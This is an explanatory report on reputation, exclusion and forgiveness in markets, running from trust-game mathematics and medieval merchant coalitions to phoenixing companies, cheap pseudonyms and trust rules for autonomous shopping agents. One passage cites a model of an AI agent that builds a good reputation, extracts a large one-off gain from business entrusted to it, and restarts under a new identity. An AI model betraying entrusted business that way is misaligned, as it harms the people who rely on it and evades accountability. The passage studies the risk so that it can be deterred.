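# Reputation, exclusion and forgiveness in markets, and trust rules for autonomous agents

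## What a trust rule does and what it is made of

A trust rule turns a party's record into a decision to deal with that party, deal within limits, or refuse. A bank applies one when it reads a credit file, and a shopper applies a looser one when he skips a seller with too many complaints. Economists study such rules under the heading of reputation. These rules matter when one side of a deal must act first and no contract or court can cheaply make the other side keep its word.

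*How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2004) describes a laboratory market in which a buyer can pay 35 in advance for an item that is worth 50 to him and costs the seller 20 to supply. If she ships it, each of them gains 15. If she keeps the money and ships nothing, she gains 35 and he loses 35. Once she has the money, she has no financial reason to ship. A buyer who foresees this won't pay, so they miss a trade that would have benefited both.

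### The trust game

*Variable temptations and black mark reputations* (Aperjis, Zeckhauser and Miao, 2014) models exchanges of this kind as a small game. The truster decides whether to rely on the trustee, who can then honour or betray that trust. If the truster refuses, both get 0. If he trusts and she honours the deal, each gets 1. If she betrays him, she gets 1 + x and he gets −1. The temptation, x, is what the trustee gains from one betrayal beyond the honest payoff. In the shipping example, x is 4/3 when payoffs are counted in units of 15. The buyer there should pay only if he thinks the seller is at least 70% likely to ship, compared with 50% for the truster in this game, because he loses more from a betrayal than he gains from an honest sale.

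If the game is played only once and x is above zero, the trustee does better by betraying. The truster can work this out beforehand and refuses, so both get 0 when both could have had 1.

Repetition changes the trustee's sums, because a betrayal today can cost her tomorrow's deals. Let s be her survival probability, the chance that she is still trading next period, and suppose that one betrayal ends all her trade, with everyone. An honest trustee earns 1 now, another 1 next period with probability s, another in the period after that with probability s², and so on:

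1 + s + s² + … = 1/(1 − s)

A trustee who betrays earns 1 + x and then nothing. Honesty pays as long as 1/(1 − s) is at least 1 + x, which rearranges to

x ≤ s/(1 − s)

At s = 0.9 the ceiling is 9. The trustee can expect nine more deals after this one, each worth 1 to her, and a temptation smaller than 9 does not make up for losing them. The ceiling is 1 at s = 0.5 and 99 at s = 0.99. The seller in the shipping example would ship if her chance of still being in business next period were at least 4/7, about 57%.

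This makes trust possible but does not guarantee it. If every truster refuses regardless of the trustee's record, a trustee has no reason to honour the occasional deal she gets, so trusters have no reason to stop refusing. Aperjis and colleagues point out that this equilibrium always exists alongside the better ones.

Temptations also vary from deal to deal. In Aperjis and colleagues' model, x is drawn at random for each deal, and only the trustee sees it. In one of their examples, s is 0.6, and x is 2 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. By the simple formula, the ceiling is 1.5, so she should betray even at 2. But she honours those deals because staying trusted keeps open the chance of a later betrayal worth 10, which makes her clean record worth more than honest payoffs alone would. She betrays when x is 10, but trusters still come out ahead on average.

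The derivation doesn't require the trustee to meet the same truster twice, only that she expects the next truster to know what she did. This matters for online trade. In five months of eBay data cited by Bolton and colleagues, 89% of encounters between a buyer and a seller were one-off. To test the effect of shared histories, they ran the shipping exchange in three markets. In the first, strangers met once and knew nothing of each other's past. In the second, strangers met once but the buyer saw the seller's full shipping history, and in the third the same pairs traded in every round. Trade between strangers was substantially more efficient with histories than without them. Histories still gave people less reason to trust, or to be trustworthy, than a lasting partnership did, even though the laboratory histories were always accurate. Bolton and colleagues attribute the gap to a public-good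 problem, in which the buyer who takes a chance on a seller bears the risk alone while the information he produces helps everyone. A shared record therefore probably deters somewhat less in practice than s/(1 − s) allows.

### Deterring and sorting

So far, we have discussed how a record deters people who could choose to behave well or badly. A record can also help trusters tell reliable people from unreliable ones. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008), a survey of the economic literature, builds its account around this difference and illustrates it with a restaurant. A chef may choose between fresh ingredients and cheap ones, and diners cannot watch him do it. Economists call this hidden choice moral hazard, and a record discourages the chef from using cheap ingredients because he could lose customers. A chef may also lack talent, a hidden trait that creates the problem of adverse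 selection. The threat of losing customers won't make him a better cook, but a record lets diners learn about him and eat elsewhere.

A truster who refuses a known betrayer may be punishing the betrayal or avoiding another one. In Aperjis and colleagues' model all trustees are alike, so a past betrayal is no evidence of character, and refusal serves only to carry out the threat that kept others honest. Where trustees differ in type, the truster has reason to refuse even without such a threat, because the next deal with a past betrayer is likely to go badly.

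Evidence from eBay suggests that sorting is a large part of what real records do. In Aperjis and colleagues' model, a trustee who is allowed several recorded betrayals before exclusion behaves better as she nears the limit. In eBay data, however, Cabral and Hortaçsu found that a seller's second negative rating arrives sooner than the first did. Aperjis and colleagues reply that the two results are compatible if sellers differ in self-control or in the temptations they face, which implies that treating trustees as identical is a simplification. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis regard the mixed case, with both hidden traits and hidden choices, as the realistic one.

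The two jobs can help each other. If everyone knows which round is the last, deterrence alone fails: a seller will cheat in the last round, so no buyer trusts her then, so she has nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Bolton and colleagues describe a solution from a 1982 paper by David Kreps and co-authors. If buyers believe that a small share of sellers would ship out of conscience, a single failure to ship shows that a seller isn't one of them. Sellers without a conscience then have a reason to ship too, at least until the last few rounds.

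### Errors in the record

A recorded betrayal is a black mark, and records contain mistakes. An honest deal earns a black mark with probability q, the false-mark rate: the parcel was lost in the post and the buyer blamed the seller. A betrayal earns no mark with probability r, the missed-betrayal rate. Both weaken the threat. An honest trustee now risks exclusion anyway, and a dishonest one may escape it, so betraying raises her chance of a mark only from q to 1 − r. Put a constant temptation and a one-mark limit into Aperjis and colleagues' equations, and the ceiling becomes

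x ≤ s(1 − q − r)/(1 − s(1 − q))

When q and r are zero, this is the earlier formula. The table gives the result at s = 0.9 for some invented error rates. The fourth column is the share of always-honest trustees who lose all trade while they could still have been trading. The last column is the average number of betrayals an always-cheating trustee commits before she can no longer trade.

| q | r | Largest temptation deterred | Honest trustees shut out | Betrayals per habitual cheat |
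|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.00 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 5.90 | 31% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 8.55 | 0% | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 4.03 | 47% | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 4.87 | 8% | 1.56 |

Five false marks in a hundred honest deals weaken deterrence far more than five missed betrayals in a hundred. False marks shorten every honest career, so a trader has less to lose by betraying. In one of Aperjis and colleagues' examples, with s at 0.98 and no missed betrayals, no limit on black marks, however strict, can sustain trust once the false-mark rate reaches 23%.

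Designers can rarely lower both rates at once without better evidence. They usually choose how much proof to demand before a complaint becomes a mark. Demanding more proof means missing more betrayals but wrongly marking fewer honest sellers. The last two rows show a marketplace that believes nearly every complaint and a more lenient one that insists on proof. With these numbers, the lenient marketplace deters the larger temptation even though it misses 40% of betrayals. But a habitual cheat finds about 50% more victims there, so the better standard depends on how many such cheats there are and how much harm each one does.

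The mix of reliable and cheating trustees also affects how a single mark should be read. Suppose q is 5%, r is 20%, and 99 trustees in 100 honour their deals while the hundredth always cheats. Ten thousand deals produce 495 false marks and 80 true ones, so about 86% of the marks belong to reliable trustees. A truster who cared only about his next deal would do well to ignore a lone mark. If all trusters did this, a mark would carry no penalty, and the trustees who had been honest for fear of one would start cheating.

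### The decisions inside every trust rule

The formulas assume that everybody refuses to deal with a betrayer, that she cannot come back under another name, and that somebody reports her. Each is a design choice. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* examines several such choices for marketplaces where reputation serves only to deter cheating, including how detailed feedback should be, what to do when it is missing, and how to admit new sellers. In markets generally, a trust rule has to settle seven matters.

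- Who enforces it. The ceiling of 9 assumes that every later truster refuses the betrayer. If only half of them do, she loses at most half of her future trade, and the ceiling falls to 4.5 or lower.
- What identity the record attaches to. A trustee who can return at once under a new name, and be as welcome as before, loses only what the name costs her.
- Who reports. Trusters may lie, stay silent or misjudge an honest accident, and much of q and r comes from here.
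- What the penalty is. Anything milder than permanent exclusion takes away less of the future and so deters a smaller temptation, but it also does less harm to a trustee with a false mark.
- How long the record lasts. An old betrayal may be a poor guide to present conduct, yet a trustee who knows that her mark will soon vanish has less to fear from it.
- How strangers enter. An honest beginner and a cheat with a fresh name both arrive with an empty record.
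- How the rule corrects errors. Appeals can remove false marks. They raise the missed-betrayal rate whenever a guilty party wins one.

### Agents that buy and sell

Autonomous agents, software that acts and transacts without a person approving each step, now raise these questions in ordinary shops. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses data from the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, counts 197 times as many agent-placed orders in the days around Black Friday 2026 as in the 2025 peak season, though from a tiny base. These orders averaged $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports data from Accertify, another fraud-prevention firm, that put agents' share of purchases well below 1%. Human supervision is also still common. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) reports that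 when Reuters tried Meta's shopping agent Muse in November 2026, Muse asked for approval before completing purchases.

Retailers have already chosen different rules. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that Amazon cut Muse off, Walmart plans to admit it within limits that Walmart sets, and Target rewrote its terms so that whatever an agent buys counts as authorised by the shopper. A merchant who wants to do more than admit or block all agents must know which agent is ordering, for whom it acts, and whether that person told it to, as Birch (2026) puts it in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*. The person or organisation behind the agent is its principal, and without a verified principal, an agent's record is hard to tie to anyone. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that builds up a good reputation, extracts a large one-off gain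 from the business entrusted to it, and restarts from a penalised position, possibly under a new identity. The loss of reputation then deters the agent's controller less if restarting costs little or the new identity can win back trade quickly.

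## How groups of traders made a ban hold

A ban deters most when everyone refuses to deal with the betrayer. This requires that other trusters hear about the betrayal and want to refuse her. For the ban to deter her, the trade she loses must also be worth more to her than what she took. If 80% of her future trusters hear about the betrayal and three quarters of those act on it, only 60% refuse her, and the ban deters less. It deters even less if she can move to a market where nobody knows her.

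It isn't obvious why a truster would join a ban, since he may have to turn down a profitable deal because of a wrong done to somebody else. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) notes that expelling a member can hurt the people who expel him, which makes the threat less believable, but shows that ostracism can still work. Economists have looked for real-world solutions among medieval merchants, though historians dispute much of what they found.

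### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa, did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Alexandria might send pepper to an agent in Palermo, who would sell it and send back the money. The agent could report a low price and keep the difference, and the merchant had little way to check. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the traders solved this problem through a "coalition". They hired one another as agents and passed on news of misconduct, so an agent who cheated one merchant risked losing work with the others. The evidence comes mostly from letters in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for old papers.

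In Greif's model, uninvolved merchants have a reason to join the ban even if they have no wish to punish anyone and all agents are equally inclined to cheat. They would have to pay a known cheat more to keep him honest. Suppose an agent can steal 10, has a 90% chance of still being in business next season, and earns nothing when out of work. Each season he also has a 20% chance of losing his job for an innocent reason, such as his employer's bankruptcy. If his record is clean, he expects to find a new employer at once. Honest work at a wage of w is then worth w/(1 − 0.9), or 10w, so a wage of 1 is enough to stop him from stealing.

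A known cheat expects that nobody else will hire him when this job ends. His chance of still having the job next season is only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so honest work is worth w/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.6w. His employer must pay him 2.8 to keep him honest, so a merchant who can hire someone else for 1 will do that instead.

This reasoning depends on merchants expecting each other to refuse to hire cheats. If they instead expect past cheats to find work easily, a past cheat has as much to lose by stealing as any other agent. Merchants can then hire him at the same wage and have no reason to avoid him. Greif calls the first expectation collectivist and attributes it to the Maghribis. He calls the second individualistic and attributes it to the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa, who relied more on courts and on an agent's fear of losing his particular employer. A merchant may also put up with some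 theft if a new agent would be hard to find.

The letters include several cases of traders harmed by a bad reputation. Merchants accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi's money. He complained that one of his correspondents was ashamed to receive his letters and that he could find no one to trade with him. Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, an agent in Tunisia, wrote that after an accusation from Egypt, people who owed him money refused to pay it. Samḥūn ben Da'ud complained that letters condemning him had reached everyone. According to Reason's *Trading on Reputation*, two creditors in Egypt were writing them after an associate there did not pay the creditors as Samḥūn had asked.

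Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reexamine the evidence and conclude that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They argue that the Maghribis used courts to enforce agreements with agents, much as European merchants did. They accept that some of the traders belonged to a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts, but say that it was not exclusive and had no clear membership.

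Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, answered Edwards and Ogilvie case by case. He points out that the word translated as "court" in Abūn's letter, *majlis*, meant a hall or any gathering place. Edwards and Ogilvie had taken it to mean a court of law. Yaḥyā's accuser did go to court several times without getting his money. He then threatened to tell Jewish communities in east and west about the matter, particularly in Jerusalem. By Greif's count, the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain four disputes between Maghribi merchants and agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts.

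The count of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it seems. As Greif notes, an effective court can also result in few lawsuits, because people behave well for fear of it. Edwards and Ogilvie also argue that records from Muslim courts, written in Arabic script, would be missing from the Geniza. Greif replies that many Arabic papers did survive there and show the traders using courts for estates and other matters. The slowness of the courts is better evidence for Greif's view. One merchant waited about ten years before he appealed to a court over a partner who had sent him neither accounts nor money.

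One of the letters describes conduct that fits two different motives. Khallūf ben Mūsā, an agent in Palermo, sold a merchant's pepper cheaply and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain with the merchant, although he had no legal duty to do so and was planning to reduce their dealings. Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation among the other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted an easy end to the partnership.

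The evidence still supports the narrower claim that news of misconduct travelled and cost traders business with people they had not wronged. According to a count that Greif cites, about 15% of the content of the merchants' letters concerned other traders' behaviour. Both sides also accept that the traders used courts. But a handful of letters can't show that every merchant joined a boycott, or how often boycotts deterred theft. Greif denies ever claiming that the group was fully closed.

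Greif found that 71% of Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly in the records worked both as merchants and as agents, compared with 21% in Genoa. This fits his theory, because other merchants can punish an agent who has goods of his own by refusing to handle them. But most of the Maghribi evidence is private letters and much of the Genoese evidence is notarised contracts, so some of the difference may come from which papers survived.

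A ban that spreads by letter is also hard to lift. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network.

### A judge who could not use force

Letters can work in a group whose members know each other by name. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) examines how a ban could work among strangers who never meet twice and know nothing about each other's past. In its model, two traders who deal honestly earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns 1 + x, and if both cheat, both get nothing. When traders have no information about their partners' past, they all cheat.

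Milgrom and colleagues add a judge who keeps records but cannot seize property or jail anyone. Each deal then has these steps:

1. Either trader can pay the judge a fee, Q, to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. They trade, honestly or otherwise.
3. A victim can complain to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he paid for a query beforehand.
4. The judge, who in the basic model always finds the truth, awards damages if the complaint is valid.
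5. The cheat decides whether to pay.
6. If he doesn't pay, the judge records this and tells later traders who ask.

Traders follow the system because each step is in their own interest. A trader pays for the query because otherwise he could not complain if cheated, so his partner would cheat him. A victim complains because he expects to collect. A cheat pays the judgment because leaving it unpaid would end his trade. A trader refuses to deal honestly with someone who has an unpaid judgment because that person has nothing left to lose and will cheat.

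Everyone pays Q in every period, so a period of honest trade is now worth 1 − Q instead of 1. Milgrom and colleagues use a discount factor where this report uses s, and with s in its place their result is

x ≤ (1 − Q) × s/(1 − s)

The damages must cost the cheat at least x, or cheating would still be profitable. They must also cover the victim's cost of complaining. But if they cost the cheat more than his future trade is worth, he will leave without paying, and victims who foresee this won't complain. The table gives three of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, in which half of what the cheat pays is lost before it reaches the victim. The last column uses the trust game's formula to show the survival probability that would be enough if everyone learned of every betrayal for free.

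| Query fee (Q) | Cost of complaining (C) | Temptation (x) | Lowest s with the judge | Lowest s if news were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.33 | 3.0 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

In the last example, damages that cost the cheat 6 give the victim 3, just enough to make complaining worthwhile. A cheat who pays can go straight back to trading, so the judge only needs to ban those who refuse to pay. In equilibrium, nobody cheats or refuses to pay.

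A dishonest judge could threaten to report an honest trader as a debtor unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist if they expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand in every later period. A trader who refuses then loses one period's business, which is less than the future profits he would lose by paying. This works only if the temptation to cheat is small enough, because a trader could also pay the bribe, cheat his next partner and give up on trading. In the last example in the table, that possibility lowers the ceiling from 6 to about 5.3. Milgrom and colleagues think the hardest case is a guilty trader who bribes the judge to hide an unpaid judgment, and they do not solve it.

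They based the model on the law merchant, a body of commercial rules that private judges supposedly applied in medieval Europe, and on the Champagne fairs, which were central to European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. This history is doubtful. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015) states that the fairs had no private judges and that a public court sat throughout each one. A study by Edwards and Ogilvie, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2011), likewise found that public institutions enforced contracts there. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, goes further and calls the familiar story of the law merchant a myth.

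Milgrom and colleagues' model shows that a judge who keeps records but has no force behind him could make a boycott work without the state. They present the model as a stylised one that belongs to no particular time or place. The fairs are poor evidence that a judge ever did this, because Milgrom and colleagues write that the fairs controlled who could enter and leave, and jailed merchants caught cheating.

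### Diamond clubs

Diamond dealers provide a more recent example. Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose members agree to take disputes with each other to the club's arbitrators instead of to court. If the losing party pays, the club keeps the case secret. If he doesn't, the club posts his name where other members will see it and informs diamond exchanges in other countries, and he can lose access to all of them.

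This resembles Milgrom and colleagues' system because only unpaid awards become public and a dealer who pays keeps his reputation. But the dealers have advantages that strangers at a fair would lack. Many have belonged to the same close religious community, where a bad name in business can also damage a family's social standing. New York courts also enforce the club's awards, so the club doesn't rely on exclusion alone.

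A club like this has less control over members who have less to gain from belonging. A dealer about to retire has few deals left to lose, and one who can find good customers elsewhere can manage without the club. As a trade spreads beyond a single community, the social penalty shrinks, and the club has to rely more on the threat of lost business.

In one extreme case among the Maghribi lawsuits, a merchant sent his brother to Fustat with a large quantity of goods. The brother became an alchemist's student, and the authorities confiscated the goods after the alchemist fled his debts. The brother later bribed the authorities to release the goods, and the merchant had to ask a court to help him get them back. Greif suggests that the brother saw his future in alchemy and no longer in trade, so he had little reason to care what other traders thought of him.

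Competing markets create the same problem. Milgrom and colleagues note that a merchant could cheat at a small fair and return to Champagne, where he was still welcome. The diamond bourses deal with this by telling each other about defaulters.

### Distrust that spreads without a record

Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community can deter cheating even if nobody knows anyone's name or keeps records. Traders meet at random, and each knows only what has happened in his own deals. He deals honestly until someone cheats him, and from then on he cheats everyone he meets. His victims do the same. A trader who cheats first therefore starts a breakdown that will eventually reach his future partners, and this prospect deters him if he cares enough about later trade.

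The breakdown can be fast. If 100 traders pair off at random in each round, two are cheating after the first betrayal, then about four, then about eight. About half have stopped trading honestly after six rounds, and almost all have after nine. The breakdown takes longer in a larger market, so traders there must care more about the distant future for the threat to work.

The system is weak at the first step. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, point out that a victim may prefer to stay honest, because this slows the collapse and lets him profit from a market that still mostly works. If victims reason this way, a cheat has less to fear. Kandori's solution works only if victims lose enough by dealing honestly with a cheat that they give up on honesty.

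The system also copes very badly with mistakes. Suppose one deal in a hundred goes wrong by accident and looks like a betrayal. With 50 deals in a round, there is a 99% chance of at least one accident within ten rounds, and one is enough to destroy the market. Milgrom and colleagues note that Kandori himself called the system "brittle". Glenn Ellison later added a random signal that everyone can see, after which all traders start afresh.

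Contagion punishes mostly innocent people because traders can't single out the cheat. A group that can identify a cheat and pass on her name has no reason to punish innocent people. Ali and Miller therefore consider targeted exclusion more relevant to markets where traders know who they are dealing with.

### Why victims may keep quiet

Targeted exclusion depends on victims reporting who cheated them. In Milgrom and colleagues' system, victims report because they expect damages. Where reporting brings no payment, a permanent ban can give them a reason not to report, as Ali and Miller show.

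In one example, three traders, Ann, Bob and Carol, meet in pairs at random times to work together. At each meeting, both partners choose how much effort to put in. An effort of *a* lowers that partner's own payoff by *a*² and raises the other's by *a* + *a*². If both choose *a*, each gains *a*. A partner who shirks while the other works gains *a*² more than that, so higher effort makes cooperation more valuable but also makes shirking more tempting. Nobody else sees what happens at a meeting. Traders can hide evidence of past dealings, but they can't invent it.

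Ali and Miller solve this in general. As an example, suppose that future meetings with any one partner are together worth three times the gain from one meeting, after discounting. Two traders who rely only on each other can then sustain an effort of 3, because shirking saves 3² = 9 and loses a relationship worth 3 × 3 = 9. If each partner always learned when Ann cheated the other, she would risk both relationships, and the three could sustain an effort of 6. But Bob can't tell Carol until he meets her, and Ann might reach Carol first and cheat her too. This reduces the sustainable effort to 3.9, assuming Bob tells Carol the truth when they meet.

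Suppose that Ann has cheated Bob, and he meets Carol, who hasn't heard. If he tells her, they both shun Ann forever. Each then has only one relationship left to lose, so they can trust each other only up to an effort of 3. Bob gets 3 from this meeting and 9 from later ones, a total of 12. If he keeps quiet, Carol puts in an effort of 3.9, because she thinks he still has two relationships to protect. Bob can then shirk and get 3.9 + 3.9², about 19.1, even if Carol never works with him again.

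So Bob hides what Ann did and cheats Carol. He has less reason to behave well once Ann is gone, and he can profit because Carol doesn't know this. Sympathy for Ann and fear of her play no part. He would report Ann only if the normal effort were no higher than 3. The traders could sustain that level without any shared ban, so the permanent ban achieves nothing.

The result extends to groups of any size. Ali and Miller consider a trader whose partners have all cheated him, except the current one. If he tells the truth, all the others face permanent exclusion and this partner is the only one he has left. He will be willing to tell the truth only if the normal level of cooperation is no higher than two isolated partners could sustain. Rewards for whistleblowers don't remove the limit in general, though in some versions of the model they let partners do better than equal sharing would allow.

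Temporary exclusion changes Bob's choice because he can expect to work with Ann again. If he cheats Carol now, he may still be serving his own ban when Ann comes back. He therefore risks losing work with Ann as well as Carol, so Carol can safely trust him with an effort above 3 even while Ann is excluded. Ann's penalty is milder than a permanent ban, but people will actually impose it. Ali and Miller prove that temporary bans beat permanent ones if traders meet often enough and there are at least four of them. With the numbers used here, four traders would be enough.

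In this construction, each ban ends at random, independently of the others. If everyone returned to good standing on the same day, Bob could cheat Carol and be forgiven along with Ann, so he would lose no trading time with Ann. The method would then work no better than relying on each pair separately.

In an experiment reported in *Exclusion and Reintegration* (Solda, 2018), when the group did not choose the length of exclusion, people excluded for longer cooperated more after they returned. When members voted on the length, the advantage of longer exclusion was smaller, and a quicker return limited retaliation. The experiment is about how people behave after a ban, not whether victims report being wronged.

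Ali and Miller's argument against permanent bans depends on Carol not knowing that Bob and Ann have met. If she knew, she could ask Bob for proof of what happened and treat his silence as a sign that something had gone wrong. Bob would then have to tell her, and permanent exclusion would work. Ali and Miller suggest that partners could make their meetings known by sending a signed, time-stamped notice to a public register before each deal. The outcome must be provable too, because otherwise Ann and Bob would both claim that the deal went well. A marketplace that records orders and deliveries itself could meet both conditions, and would then have less need to forgive betrayers just to keep victims talking.

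## Tying a record to an identity that is costly to replace

A ban punishes a betrayer only if she can't come back as a stranger. At a survival probability of 0.9, a ban that everybody respects deters temptations up to 9. Suppose instead that she can get a new name at a cost of c, and that trusters treat the new name as well as the old one. A betrayal then costs her only c, and only if she is still trading next period, so the ceiling becomes

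x ≤ s × c

Economists call it whitewashing when a trader drops a name with a bad record and returns under a new one. If a new name costs half the profit on one honest deal, the ceiling falls from 9 to 0.45. It returns to 9 only if the name costs 10, which is everything the trader can expect to earn with it.

### Companies that close and reopen

A company has its own name and its own debts, so its owner can leave both behind. In Britain, "phoenixing" means letting an indebted company fail and carrying on the same business through a new one. The Insolvency Service's *Burton fire alarms boss banned after failing to pay more than £300,000* (2026) describes a man who did this with two fire-alarm companies. The first ended up owing £185,538 in tax. He stopped trading through it in December 2021 and carried on with the second, which ran up another £142,092. Over about six years he paid himself £387,195,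 while the tax authority, HMRC, received £5,368.

The tax debt belonged to the first company, so the second could start without it. The Insolvency Service, which investigates failed companies, can instead penalise the person by disqualifying him from running any company. But somebody has to notice if he ignores the ban. The Insolvency Service's *Landscaping boss ignored director ban and racked up £300,000 in unpaid tax* (2026) reports that a landscaper received a ban of three and a half years in 2019, after his first company had failed. He went on running a second company until July 2022, and it ended up owing HMRC £217,498. His new ban lasts 12 years.

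HMRC first estimated that it lost more than £500 million to phoenixing in 2022–23, or 15% of its tax debt losses, according to the National Audit Office's *Small businesses evading tax leave HMRC billions out of pocket*. City AM's *HMRC loses over £800m to small business ‘phoenixing’* reports a later estimate of £836 million, about a fifth of the total. The Insolvency Service disqualified 6,274 directors between 2018–19 and 2023–24, but only seven of them specifically for phoenixing. That probably understates enforcement, since the agency may have banned other phoenixing directors on different grounds. Ingham's *Insolvency Service puts phoenixing directors at top of new strategy* (2026) reports that the agency has since made phoenixing the top priority of its five-year plan and assigned 50 new investigators to it.

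Britain could stop phoenixing by banning anyone whose company fails from starting another, but the ban would also punish people who failed honestly. The tax lawyer Dan Neidle, quoted in City AM, says a builder who goes bust and sets up a new building company isn't running a scam unless he does it to escape his creditors. An investigator has to know who was behind both companies to tell an honest restart from a scam.

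### Why free names make newcomers suspect

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model what happens when people can freely change their names. Players pair off at random in each round. If both deal honestly, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the honest partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, some players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but not who is using it.

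If nobody can change names, players can safely trust newcomers and punish only people who cheated in the previous round. Cheating raises a player's payoff by 1, and a round of punishment lowers it by 2, so she is better off being honest if she has more than a 50% chance of staying for the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheater can come back as a newcomer, whom everyone trusts.

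Players could respond by distrusting newcomers only in the round after somebody has cheated. This works in a small group that never makes mistakes. But if 1,000 players each slip up 1% of the time, only about one round in 23,000 has no slips, so newcomers would still almost always face distrust.

Friedman and Resnick find that the best stable arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who still deal honestly because they will soon be veterans themselves. A veteran who cheats another veteran and then changes her name has to go through this treatment as a newcomer again.

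Veterans need to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings when the survival probability is 0.9. A cheat who returns under a new name has a 0.9 chance of meeting a veteran, who might cheat her and leave her 2 worse off. She has a 0.1 chance of meeting another newcomer, whom she can no longer cheat for an extra 1. Including the 0.9 chance that she survives, her expected loss is 0.9 × 0.58 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1), or about 1, which cancels what she gained by cheating.

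Each newcomer loses about 1.05 in her first round. Veterans receive half of this, and nobody receives the other half, about 0.53. In a fully honest market she could expect to earn 10 over her career, so free names reduce the value of trade by about 5%. The loss is 1% if s is 0.98 and 14% if s is 0.75, so it is largest in markets where people come and go quickly.

Veterans must expect to earn enough more than newcomers to make a good name worth keeping. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to move value from newcomers to veterans. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large market with occasional mistakes. Probation, in which newcomers start with small deals, wastes more in their model because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

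The dues for newcomers can be milder in practice. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once. When people traded cards from the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation sent his card first. Distrust can also drive honest people away. In an example Friedman and Resnick cite, a girl who said she was 15 spent months deceiving an online group for parents of premature babies. The group then began checking that members really were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

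When new names are free, a market's treatment of newcomers also limits every other penalty, because a known cheat who is treated worse than a newcomer will return under a new name. A market that welcomes newcomers therefore can't punish anyone much, even if its rules include bans.

### Charging for a name, or issuing one to each person

An entry fee can replace the dues. If the market shares the fees among existing members, no value is lost, because the money only changes hands. But it is hard to set one fee for people with different means. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a fee reduces a wealthy player's payoff by only a hundredth as much as a poor player's. With a survival probability of 0.9, a fee of about 1.1 is enough to stop a poor player from cheating and returning under a new identity, but it takes a fee of about 111 to stop a wealthy one. A poor player can expect to earn only 10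 from the market, so the higher fee would keep him out.

Friedman and Resnick also mention a bond, which an honest trader gets back. A bond needs somebody to decide who has misbehaved, and that person will make mistakes. Suppose a trustee can change names freely and forfeits a bond of B whenever she earns a black mark. With the error rates q and r from before, the bond deters her if

x ≤ (1 − q − r) × B

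With a false-mark rate of 5% and a missed-betrayal rate of 20%, a temptation of 2 requires a bond of about 2.7. An honest trustee then loses about 0.13 per deal to false marks, out of a profit of 1. Unlike a ban, the bond deters betrayal even on her last deal in the market.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime identifier", which an intermediary gives each person once for each "arena", such as a marketplace or a set of support groups. People can still use ordinary names, but others refuse to trust anyone who does, because that choice suggests the person wants to be able to disappear. The scheme restores almost full cooperation without shutting out the poor.

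The identifier need not reveal who its owner is. Friedman and Resnick use an existing cryptographic method, the blind signature, which they compare to an envelope with carbon paper inside:

1. The player writes a new identifier on a letter and seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper.
2. She signs the outside with her real signature and sends it to the intermediary.
3. The intermediary checks that she has never had an identifier for this arena, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies this signature onto the letter.
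4. She opens the envelope and shows other traders the signed letter.

The intermediary knows that she has an identifier but not which one. It could still guess if a new identifier appeared in the market just after her request, so she should wait a while before using hers. She could get extra identifiers by borrowing other people's real signatures, but Friedman and Resnick expect few people to lend a signature that is also valid for much else in their lives.

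Moore (2018) similarly points out that a durable identity only has to stay the same within a particular setting and doesn't have to be a real name. He treats linking a person's conduct across settings as a separate matter, and much of the loss of privacy comes from that linking. An identifier used across every online auction would make a bad record harder to escape than one used on a single site. But in Friedman and Resnick's example, a seller of sex toys may not want to use the same identifier to sell children's toys.

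### When a good reputation makes theft more tempting

In the models so far, a better record gives a trader more to lose but doesn't change how much she can take. Real customers entrust more to a seller with a better record. Gatta and colleagues include this in their model of an agent that can restart after a theft.

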